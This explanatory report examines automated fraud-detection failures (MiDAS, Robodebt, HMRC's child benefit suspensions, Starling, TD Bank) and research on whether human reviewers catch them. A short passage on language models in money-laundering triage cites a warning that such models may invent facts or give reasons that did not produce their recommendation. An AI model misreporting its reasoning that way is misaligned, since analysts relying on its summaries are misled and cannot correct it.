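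Appeals were the first clear sign of trouble. The state's auditor general published an audit of the system, titled *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)*, in February 2016. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of the appeals the auditors reviewed, according to the trade publication Open Minds in *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 and that the unemployment agency won only 21% of the appeals that did not involve fraud.

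But most people never appealed. A second audit, in April 2016, found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to another fault in how the agency had imported data into the new system. As a result, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The agency stopped issuing findings made by computer alone in August 2015, but it did not extend its review to every case until US Representative Sander Levin and others pressed for it.

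By December 2016 Michigan had repaid $5.4 million, and in August 2017 it announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. The fund that received penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators had taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

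A class action took much longer. In January 2024, more than eight years after the computer had stopped making findings alone, a judge approved a $20 million settlement, according to the State of Michigan's *Class action settlement approved by court of claims* (2024). Few of the accused could share in it, because the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 could claim. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that the agency had first estimated that the system affected more than 40,000 people, but the lawyers identified 8,205 who were eligible, and 3,206 filed claims.

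### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging error on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, its Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). The department divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount in each fortnight. Benefit entitlement, however, depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

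In this simplified, invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a claimant earns above A$150 in that fortnight. A woman is out of work for the first half of the year, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays A$1,600 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$20,800 by the end of the year. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her earnings are A$800 a fortnight.

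| Her 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$175 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$2,275 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$4,225 |

She owes nothing, but the formula produces a debt of A$4,225. If *n* is the number of fortnights she spent on benefit without earnings and *Y* is her income for the year, then under these rules

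false debt = *n* × 0.5 × (*Y*/26 − 150),

as long as her average earnings are between A$150 and A$1,150 a fortnight. Her false debt therefore rises with wages she earned after she had stopped claiming. Each extra A$1,000 from the new job adds A$250 to it.

Averaging can also create a debt for someone who claims all year. If she earned A$1,600 one fortnight and nothing the next, all year, and reported it correctly, she would be due A$6,500 over the year. Averaging would put her entitlement at A$4,550, leaving her with a debt of A$1,950. The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the public inquiry into the scheme, notes on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that many benefit recipients do not work standard full-time hours. He adds that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax and academic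 years do not coincide.

*Accountability and justice*, the 2022 Australian Senate committee report that called for that inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

Australia's scheme has no error rate from a case-by-case review like Michigan's. In 2020 the government cut to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly by averaging people's income, so in one sense all of those debts failed. Some of the people billed may have under-reported their earnings, but an averaged figure could not show which ones.

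The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Claimants challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous first-tier rulings there rejected averaging, and that several oversight agencies held inquiries. The government continued to raise debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop.

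In August 2022 the government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. It examined who had designed the scheme and how the government had handled warnings and complaints about it. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its final report in July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). The report also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner, two of the bodies citizens can turn to when an agency mistreats them. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some of them only in principle.

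The government settled a class action in 2020, the year it wiped out the averaged debts, and agreed to a further settlement in 2025.

### The UK's child benefit suspensions

Child benefit goes to people in the UK who are responsible for a child. Once HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, has accepted a claim, it may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. A family that emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore keep receiving the money for years. Fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, about 2% of spending on the benefit.

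HMRC used travel records held by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to find families who had left the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what followed. The Home Office matched claimants with airline passenger data and sent HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Airlines collect this data before departure, so it includes people who missed or cancelled a flight. The data also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The same was true of a family that left Northern Ireland by air and came back through Dublin and over the land border.

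HMRC knew about these limits, and the Home Office had advised that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show wages taxed through an employer, and dropped the case of anyone who still had a job in the UK. Those staff were not available when the full scheme began in August 2025. HMRC used temporary staff instead, judged the PAYE check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The period searched for absences also grew from 12 months to five years, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had started.

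By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and had suspended payment at the start of every one. HMRC told the auditors that none of these suspensions were automated decisions, because a member of staff had to act before a payment stopped. But HMRC had removed the step at which that person would have looked for evidence that the family was still in the country.

As of April 2026, HMRC had found that 14,156 of the 23,794 claimants (59%) were eligible or had passed the PAYE check. It had judged 9,010 (38%) ineligible, and the other 3% were unresolved. The 59% may include people who did not live in the UK, because after the scheme ran into trouble HMRC let people confirm their residence by telephone, without documents. The 38% may include people who were entitled to the money, because HMRC also ends payments to those who never reply.

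HMRC's alerts were right 38% of the time, compared with 4.5% in the earlier example of a bank looking for launderers. That would be a good reason to write to a family, but HMRC stopped the payments before asking any questions. It had done the same in the pilot, where 1,411 of the 3,656 families whose payments it stopped turned out to be eligible. The pilot's results had encouraged HMRC because 61% of its enquiries found an ineligible claim, compared with about half in its other checks on child benefit.

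Parents revealed the problem by phoning HMRC, which handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week of 15 September and 2,798 in the week of 20 October. Formal complaints about child benefit had not risen, and HMRC had no targets for how claimants were treated. Staff had begun to see the problem by mid-October, but HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, the most in any week. It stopped opening them at the end of the month.

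By then The Detail, an investigative news site in Northern Ireland, and the Guardian had published the story. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes Sharna Vincent, whose family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. Two years later HMRC wrote to her about the trip. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that another family never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC also questioned claims for children born after the family had supposedly emigrated.

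Claimants whose records showed travel to European Economic Area countries, probably the majority, had to prove their residence by answering a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested. In November MPs called HMRC's approach "cavalier", as the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported, and John-Paul Marks, who runs HMRC, apologised.

HMRC brought back a simpler PAYE check by the end of October and used it to restore 5,327 payments automatically, with arrears. It had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but could not tell the auditors how long the average family had waited. It paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. HMRC estimates that the same 23,794 enquiries saved £60 million.

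When HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026, it gave families at least a month to reply before suspending payments, and it again checked PAYE records first. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the travel data, and excluded Northern Ireland families who had travelled to Ireland and children born after the supposed departure. It began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one.

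### Starling's sanctions screening

Starling, a British app-based bank, used software to check its customers against the UK's Consolidated List of people under financial sanctions. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a wrong setting dating from 20 July 2017 limited the check to listed people with UK citizenship or residence, who made up only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list.

The fault applied to every personal customer, and Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. No customer lost an account because of it, but it may have let sanctioned people open accounts, and Starling found that at least one had done so between December 2019 and November 2023. After correcting the setting in February 2023, Starling screened all 3.5 million active customers again and received about 48,000 alerts, which its staff then reviewed. Starling had also been checking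 payments with a tool designed for checking customers. It re-examined almost four million past payments, which produced 795,712 alerts, and reported a number of possible breaches to the authorities.

The bank found the wrong setting in January 2023, when its compliance staff reviewed the whole screening process. They discovered that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. Nobody had noticed, because Starling did not track how many alerts the system produced. The bank also had no record of ever testing the system.

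The FCA had already seen part of the problem by March 2021, when it wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have links to it, contrary to the bank's own policy. Starling accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to the UK without the authorities knowing, and gave the FCA little explanation of why it was comfortable with that. It did not correct the setting for almost two years.

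Starling had no customers to repay, but the FCA fined it £28.96 million, reduced from £40.96 million because the bank settled early. The fine also covered the 54,359 accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers after agreeing in September 2021 not to open any. Because a control had failed to update, the bank let back in 294 people it had previously removed over financial crime. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised. It now screens customers daily instead of every 14 days, and monitors the number of alerts.

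### Which errors a case reviewer could have caught

Some of the mistakes were visible in a single file. For example, an HMRC official who saw that a child was born after the family had supposedly left could have closed the case in a minute. If HMRC had run the PAYE check first, the 5,327 families it cleared would not have had their payments suspended. But of the 18,467 families the check did not clear, 8,829 (48%) were also eligible. For most of the wrongly suspended families, HMRC needed to ask them a question before stopping their payments.

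Contacting the claimant would have helped in Michigan too. In 15% of the reversals that the agency had explained by May 2017, the new evidence came from reaching the claimant, and in another 7.5% it came from information that arrived after the original decision. Staff could also consider whether someone had meant to deceive the agency, since a wage mismatch does not establish intent. Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud finding there and contacted the claimant or the employer when they needed more information.

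Michigan reversed 85% of computer-only findings and 44% of those that had also gone to an investigator, which suggests that human involvement helped. But the agency did not choose at random which cases went to investigators, and those cases may have been stronger to begin with. Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. Wage averaging probably explains it. The 72% of reversals that came from averaging were all in cases where staff had played some part. An investigator who accepts that a quarter's wages can be spread over 13 weeks will confirm the computer's finding, however carefully he or she reads the file. The practice ended because the US Department of Labor disallowed it.

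Robodebt shows how little correcting individual cases can achieve when an institution does not want to reconsider its rule. Payslips would have exposed the false debt in the example above, and tribunal members did reject averaging in the cases before them. But each ruling helped one claimant, and the department kept sending averaged debts to others. To stop the scheme, someone with power over it had to accept that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. The UK Post Office's Horizon prosecutions continued in a similar way, as courts tried branch managers one at a time on evidence from faulty accounting software.

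Other faults were hard to see in a single case. An HMRC official handling one match could not tell that the search period had grown from one year to five. About 800 of the families HMRC suspended lived in Northern Ireland, and the pattern in their journeys home would have been easier to recognise across a group of cases. Investigating the first 100 matches before suspending anyone would have quickly revealed the scale of the problem, because at the error rate HMRC eventually recorded, it could have expected to find more than 50 eligible families.

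Starling's reviewers could not have caught the fault, because the software sent them nothing to review. Reading the files of customers it had passed would hardly have helped either, because there was only one known sanctioned person among millions. Starling could instead have tested the system with a name that should set off an alert. Entering the details of one person picked at random from the Consolidated List as a new customer would have had an almost 99% chance of exposing the fault.

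## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers do not always notice when an alert is wrong. Michigan reversed 44% of the unchallenged fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. Such failures may be caused by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Reviewers can also override a sound output because they trust their own judgement more, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Reviewers need to override the software sometimes, but it is hard to know when.

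### Pressures on someone who reviews alerts

When real cases are rare, reviewers get used to dismissing alerts. In the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, only 950 of the 20,930 alerts concerned launderers. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 95% of the time, while a careful analyst who misjudged one customer in ten would be right 90% of the time. A bank that graded staff on simple accuracy would therefore rate the first analyst higher. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of AI-assisted lending and sentencing under UK law, argues that a warning's effect on a decision-maker depends partly on how often warnings appear. Hong Kong's regulator found that banks had closed some alerts about wealthy customers without sufficient justification, which may have happened because reviewers had got used to dismissing them.

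Analysts are blamed mainly for missing launderers, which pushes them the other way, towards the caution that the industry insider Mariola Marzouk described. Approving the freeze is safer for the analyst, and agreeing with the software is easier to defend than disagreeing.

Quotas make both mistakes more likely. The earlier estimate of more than 10,000 hours of review was based on half an hour per alert. If a manager expects each analyst to review 300 alerts a day, an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds per alert. That is enough time to read the software's reasons but not to telephone the customer or wait for an invoice, so a hurried analyst will tend to choose whichever outcome takes less work. If closing an alert requires a written explanation and escalating it takes one click, analysts will tend to escalate. The same analyst may also follow the software's ranking, closing low-scoring alerts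 unread and approving freezes on high-scoring ones just as quickly.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested how far professionals follow AI advice about whom to lend to or hire. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany first acted as applicants. In the lending task, each borrowed 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, invested it to get 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. In the hiring task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The team then trained AI models to use age, education, income and an interview score to predict who would do well. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, which a "fair" version left out.

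In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 had advice from the generic one. The researchers told those with advice which kind of model they had, and paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

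Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the bankers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Ignoring the AI's advice lowered their average return on every 100 units lent.

| AI advice | Return on the bankers' own choices | Return if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | – |
| Fair model | 107 | 115 |
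| Generic model | 110 | 120 |

Bankers without AI did about as well as random selection, and AI advice did not improve their results. The professionals did not resist the discriminatory model more than the fair one. The discriminatory model's advice tilted their choices against women and Italians, while those with the fair model overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so a bank cannot rely on reviewers' own accounts of how they use AI advice.

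The experiment gave the professionals much less information than a bank's analyst would have. They had six facts about each applicant and could not ask for more. In later interviews, 13 of them complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The AI's advantage may also be overstated, because the team did not test its models on applicants outside the training data.

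Automation bias does appear in other settings. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, where an institution most needs a monitor.

### What hundreds of other experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older, non-generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do worse on decisions and better when people alone outperformed the AI.

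*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. It finds that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by a similar margin, 0.53 standard deviations. They did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, though this figure rests on the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself. AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

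If screening software were better than analysts at telling true alerts from false ones, these averages would suggest that letting analysts overrule it usually makes the outcome worse. But analysts can also do work the software doesn't, such as asking a customer where the money came from. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this is only a correlation.

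### Loan officers who overrule the software

The evidence about overrides is better in lending than in money-laundering screening, because a lender eventually finds out whether its borrowers repaid. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that a Chinese company made to small businesses in 2024. An AI system recommended whether to approve each application and on what terms. One of 24 loan officers, assigned at random, then interviewed the borrower online for about half an hour and made the final decision.

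The officers lent more than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, against an estimated 12,109 under the AI's terms, a gain of about 9%. Yet the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. The changes helped most when officers had learned things that were hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would provide support or why the business had been sued. They helped less at peak hours, around national holidays, and when officers asked again for figures the AI had already processed.

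In July 2024 the company began judging officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, the officers' personal knowledge of borrowers added more value, but their fatigue and distrust of the AI also did more damage. The researchers had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned, assuming that borrowers would have defaulted at the same rate. They had no data on rejected applicants, who are the closest equivalent in lending to customers whose accounts a bank has wrongly closed.

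*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) suggests why some overrides work. In this field experiment, some loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an accurate algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Those who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were more accurate. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. Evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions.

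*Second Opinions*, by Woo, Kim and Ryu, uses data from LendingClub, a US lending platform that sent some borrowers to human reviewers at random. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those reviewed by a person paid higher interest. The increases helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's estimate, so the reviewers had spotted real risk. But the researchers attribute part of the increase to caution, because reviewers stand to lose more from setting a rate too low than too high. A bank analyst who worries only about missing crimes has a similar reason to be too strict.

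The ability to override a system well may also be uncommon. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a study of 62 judges in which only some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. *Unequal Uncertainty* notes that nobody has a reliable way to identify such people in advance. A lender can at least check later whether the reviewer or the system was right, but a bank that closes accounts on suspicion of money laundering rarely can.

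### People and language models judging fraud

Banks increasingly use language models for work that analysts used to do. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared models with people who advised investors about possible frauds. The people endorsed high-risk fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, and the models almost never did. When an investor kept pressing, the people withheld warnings in 16% to 26% of high-risk cases, depending on how strong the signs of fraud were, while the models almost never withheld them. The researchers had predicted that the models would be more vulnerable to pressure than the people.

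This is good evidence that models can catch frauds that people miss. But a model that warned about everything would never miss a fraud, so a model that judges bank customers must also avoid false alarms. An unnecessary warning may lead an investor to miss a good opportunity, but an unnecessary freeze can leave a customer unable to pay rent.

Language models can also make a reviewer's job harder. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) warn that a model sorting money-laundering alerts may invent facts or give reasons that did not lead to its recommendation. The system they propose must cite evidence for and against suspicion and list what is missing. It then changes a small detail of the case and checks whether the recommendation and reasons change to match. Without such checks, an analyst who reads only a fluent summary cannot see what the model left out, and at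 96 seconds an alert, analysts may read nothing else.

### How accurate would a reviewer have to be?

Reviewers can make better decisions than the software and still fail to prevent most of the harm. Suppose the bank in the earlier example closes the account of every flagged customer its reviewers do not clear. The table compares no review with three kinds of reviewer, whose error rates are invented.

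| Reviewer | Innocent customers who lose accounts | Launderers who lose accounts | Share of closures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,980 | 950 | 95% |
| Deferential: clears 10% of false alerts and no true ones | 17,982 | 950 | 95% |
| Careful: clears 90% of false alerts and 10% of true ones | 1,998 | 855 | 70% |
| Dismissive: clears 98% of false alerts and 60% of true ones | 400 | 380 | 51% |

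The deferential reviewer barely changes the result, although the bank could truthfully say that a person had looked at every case. The dismissive reviewer makes the fewest wrong closures but lets 570 launderers keep their accounts. A bank therefore has to count wrong closures and missed launderers separately, and it can only estimate how many launderers it missed.

If *F* is the number of false alerts, *T* the number of true ones, *s* the share of false alerts the reviewer clears and *m* the share of true alerts the reviewer clears by mistake, then

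share of closures that are wrong = *F*(1 − *s*) / (*F*(1 − *s*) + *T*(1 − *m*)).

With *m* at 10%, the reviewer would have to clear 95.7% of the false alerts for even half of the closures to be right, and 99.5% for nine in ten. Few people could stay that accurate through a long queue. A second careful reviewer who checked the remaining 2,853 customers would leave about 200 innocent people and 770 launderers, and cut the share of wrong closures to 21%. This assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both read the same wrong entry in a customer's file, the second will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

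Time is the other constraint. If the deferential reviewer spends 96 seconds on each alert and the careful one half an hour, careful review takes about 9,900 more hours and spares about 16,000 more innocent customers. That is about 37 minutes of extra work per customer spared, which seems small compared with the loss of a bank account. False alerts take up about 27% of the hours of teams that fight financial crime, according to an industry estimate cited in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026). Whether a bank pays for more careful review depends on whether it counts the harm to wrongly flagged customers as a cost.

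*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out the choice for payment fraud. Compared with having people review everything, the firm's gain from automating some decisions is

gain = *c*(*N* − *H*) − *ηA* + (1 − *η*)*B* − *γG*.

Here *N* is the number of cases, *H* the number that people still review, *c* the cost of a review and *η* the share of fraud that reviewers catch. *A* is the value of the fraud that the software approves, *B* the value of the fraud it blocks and *G* the value of the legitimate payments it blocks. The firm assigns a cost *γ* to each pound of legitimate payments blocked. It saves on reviews and stops fraud that people would have missed, but it lets through fraud that people would have caught and inconveniences honest customers.

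Suppose the software makes 20,000 decisions without human review, approves £400,000 of fraud, and blocks £600,000 of fraud and £1 million of legitimate payments. The firm puts the cost of a blocked legitimate payment at 5p in the pound. If reviewers would catch 90% of the fraud, automation is cheaper only when each review costs more than £17.50. If they would catch half, automation is cheaper even when review is free. But if the firm counts 50p in the pound for the harm to honest customers, automation is cheaper than reviewers who catch half the fraud only when each review costs more than £20. The case for review can therefore depend on how heavily the firm weighs its customers' losses. The formula also favours review because it leaves out legitimate payments that reviewers block by mistake.

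### Ben Green's objection

Legislators often respond to faulty software by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 such policies and cites evidence that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. If they can't, Green argues, requiring oversight leaves a faulty tool unsafe but makes it easier to adopt, because officials can point to the person in charge. The policies then give a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

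HMRC's child benefit scheme fits this description, since an employee acted on every suspension but no longer made the check that could have revealed a mistake. Human involvement can also lead people to trust an outcome more than they should. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank. When a human banker had the final say over AI investment advice, the quality of the advice did not fall and customers followed it more. That may be good for investors, but a customer who trusts a wrongful closure because a person approved it is less likely to challenge it.

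Workload is part of the problem, and an employer could change it. Green says overseers "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Green's critics could accept all of this and still argue for better review, because a person can find out things that are missing from the data.

Several studies support that reply. A research brief in UCLA Anderson Review reports that local loan officers rejected 3.6% of home-purchase applications and remote officers 5.6%, yet the local officers' loans defaulted no more often. The gap was widest for borrowers who looked risky on paper. The comparison is between two groups of people, not between people and software, but it shows that knowing a borrower's circumstances can add to what is in the file. A case study of lending by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded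 that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a score may treat a fall in income during parental leave as a sign of trouble, while a loan officer would expect the income to recover.

People may also notice when conditions have changed. *When Models Fail* (2025) found that automated underwriting of car loans, measured by defaults, got substantially worse when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the data. An older field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta gave some suppliers more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendations on how much credit to extend to business customers. Chen and colleagues report that the extra freedom was associated with a larger fall in credit risk.

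The two sides mostly describe different kinds of reviewers. Green's objection is strongest when the reviewer sees only the software's output and has seconds to approve it. The reply relies on reviewers like the Chinese loan officers, who had half an hour, talked with the borrower and could change the terms, and even they made many loans worse. The objection also holds when a reviewer has time but accepts the same faulty premise as the software, as Michigan's investigators probably did with averaged wages. The evidence supports review that brings in new information, but gives little support to merely requiring a person to approve the result.

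Green proposes that agencies first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. HMRC's pilot shows why this second stage might matter. HMRC found the results encouraging, but outside reviewers might have seen the number of eligible families whose payments had stopped as a warning.

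## Does automation reduce corruption inside the institution?

An employee who can clear an innocent customer can also deliberately clear a guilty one, for money or because a manager wants to keep the customer's business. Supporters of automation argue that a fixed rule can't be bribed, while every decision an employee makes, such as opening an account, closing an alert or lifting a freeze, gives criminals someone to bribe and managers someone to pressure.

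The risk of corruption grows with the number of people who can act alone. Suppose any one of 20 employees can lift a freeze, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to do it for a bribe. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 200 such employees, it is about 87%. Hiring more reviewers to protect customers from mistakes also gives a criminal more people to approach, unless the bank limits what each reviewer can do alone.

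### TD Bank's bribed employees

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay almost $1.9 billion to settle the criminal case, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank also accepted the Justice Department's detailed account of what went wrong, the *Statement Of Facts*, so the main events are not in dispute.

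The largest scheme belonged to Da Ying Sze, whom bank staff knew as David. Between January 2018 and February 2021, his network moved about $474 million through TD, mostly by depositing cash at its branches. He gave branch employees more than $57,000 in retail gift cards, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 moved, so that they would keep processing his transactions.

Prosecutors have since charged individual employees. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant branch manager in New York, processed about 1,680 bank cheques for Sze's network and left Sze's name off the legally required cash reports. He knew TD had closed other accounts linked to Sze, and a colleague had warned him the activity looked like money laundering, according to the Justice Department's *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*.

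In another scheme, employees in New Jersey and Florida opened accounts for networks that sent money to Colombia. Leonardo Ayala, a retail banker in Florida, issued more than 150 debit cards to shell companies. He also unblocked cards that TD had restricted for questionable activity, according to the Justice Department's *Former TD Bank Employee Pleads Guilty to Accepting Bribes* (2026). Gerardo Aquino, who worked at a branch in Hollywood, Florida, pleaded guilty to similar crimes in October 2026. He had opened fraudulent accounts and overridden restrictions on accounts that the bank had frozen, according to Once's *Former TD Bank worker pleads guilty to $4.8M money laundering* (2026).

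| Employee | Bribes | Money involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilfredo Aquino | Over $11,000 | About $92 million in bank cheques | 46 months in prison, July 2026 |
| Edward Low | At least $26,700 | About $485,000 of fraud at TD | 24 months in prison, July 2026 |
| Leonardo Ayala | Over $6,000 | About $5.5 million | 24 months in prison, June 2026 |
| Gerardo Aquino | Over $8,000 | About $4.8 million | Pleaded guilty, October 2026; sentencing due March 2027 |

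In a separate scheme from Sze's, Low took bribes to pass on confidential customer information, which his accomplices used to take over accounts and steal from their owners. Oscar Nunez-Flores, a fifth employee, pleaded guilty in January 2026 to taking bribes and helping a network move more than $26 million to Colombia.

The Ayala and Gerardo Aquino cases are the best evidence for automation. TD's controls had restricted the right cards and accounts, but an employee removed the restrictions for a few thousand dollars. Ayala received about $1 for every $900 that left the country. TD also had good rules that no software enforced. Its policy capped the number of debit cards for a business account at 15, but corrupt employees issued more than 50 for some accounts. Software that blocked the sixteenth card would have cost little and stopped them.

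Branch staff also had the clearest view of what Sze was doing. They watched one man deposit cash into other people's accounts while the account holder sat in the background, which the deposit records alone would not have shown. One employee wrote in an internal report that the group was possibly laundering money. In late 2020 a branch manager begged his regional managers to act because his tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. If TD had replaced those tellers with deposit machines, Sze would have had nobody to bribe, but the bank would also have lost the people best placed to notice the scheme.

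### Who controls the software

TD's managers did more damage than its bribed employees, and the Justice Department does not allege that anyone bribed the managers. Senior executives expected every department's budget, including the one for fighting money laundering, to stay flat from year to year while the bank's profits grew. Each alert cost money to review, so the cheapest way to stay within budget was to have fewer alerts.

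From at least 2014 to late 2022, the bank added no new monitoring rules and removed at least nine. For transactions with the countries it considered riskiest, executives approved threshold changes only if they would not increase the number of false positives. Between 2018 and 2022, the bank tested the threshold of just one of its roughly 40 US rules. It also left whole categories of transactions out of the system, so between January 2018 and April 2024 the software did not examine 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion. Most of that money was probably legitimate, but the bank had no automated way to check.

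In one of these decisions, in about 2011, TD switched off several rules that flagged large cash deposits by businesses. It intended to adjust them and turn them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. With one of those rules running, the system would have raised about 271 alerts on business accounts that Sze's network controlled, and another 161 on the main account of a supposed jewellery business that moved about $120 million before TD reported it. Sze's bribes of gift cards kept the tellers cooperative, but the software had already stopped checking for large cash deposits by businesses.

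Managers also weakened reporting by employees. The team that handled reports from branches was understaffed, so in August 2020 a manager let it tell branches that they did not have to keep reporting certain customers, including Sze's network, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several branch employees concluded that the bank accepted the activity. Meanwhile, a senior compliance executive regularly received reports that listed the network's accounts as extreme outliers. She was the only recipient, but she assumed that other executives received them too, so she did not read them carefully.

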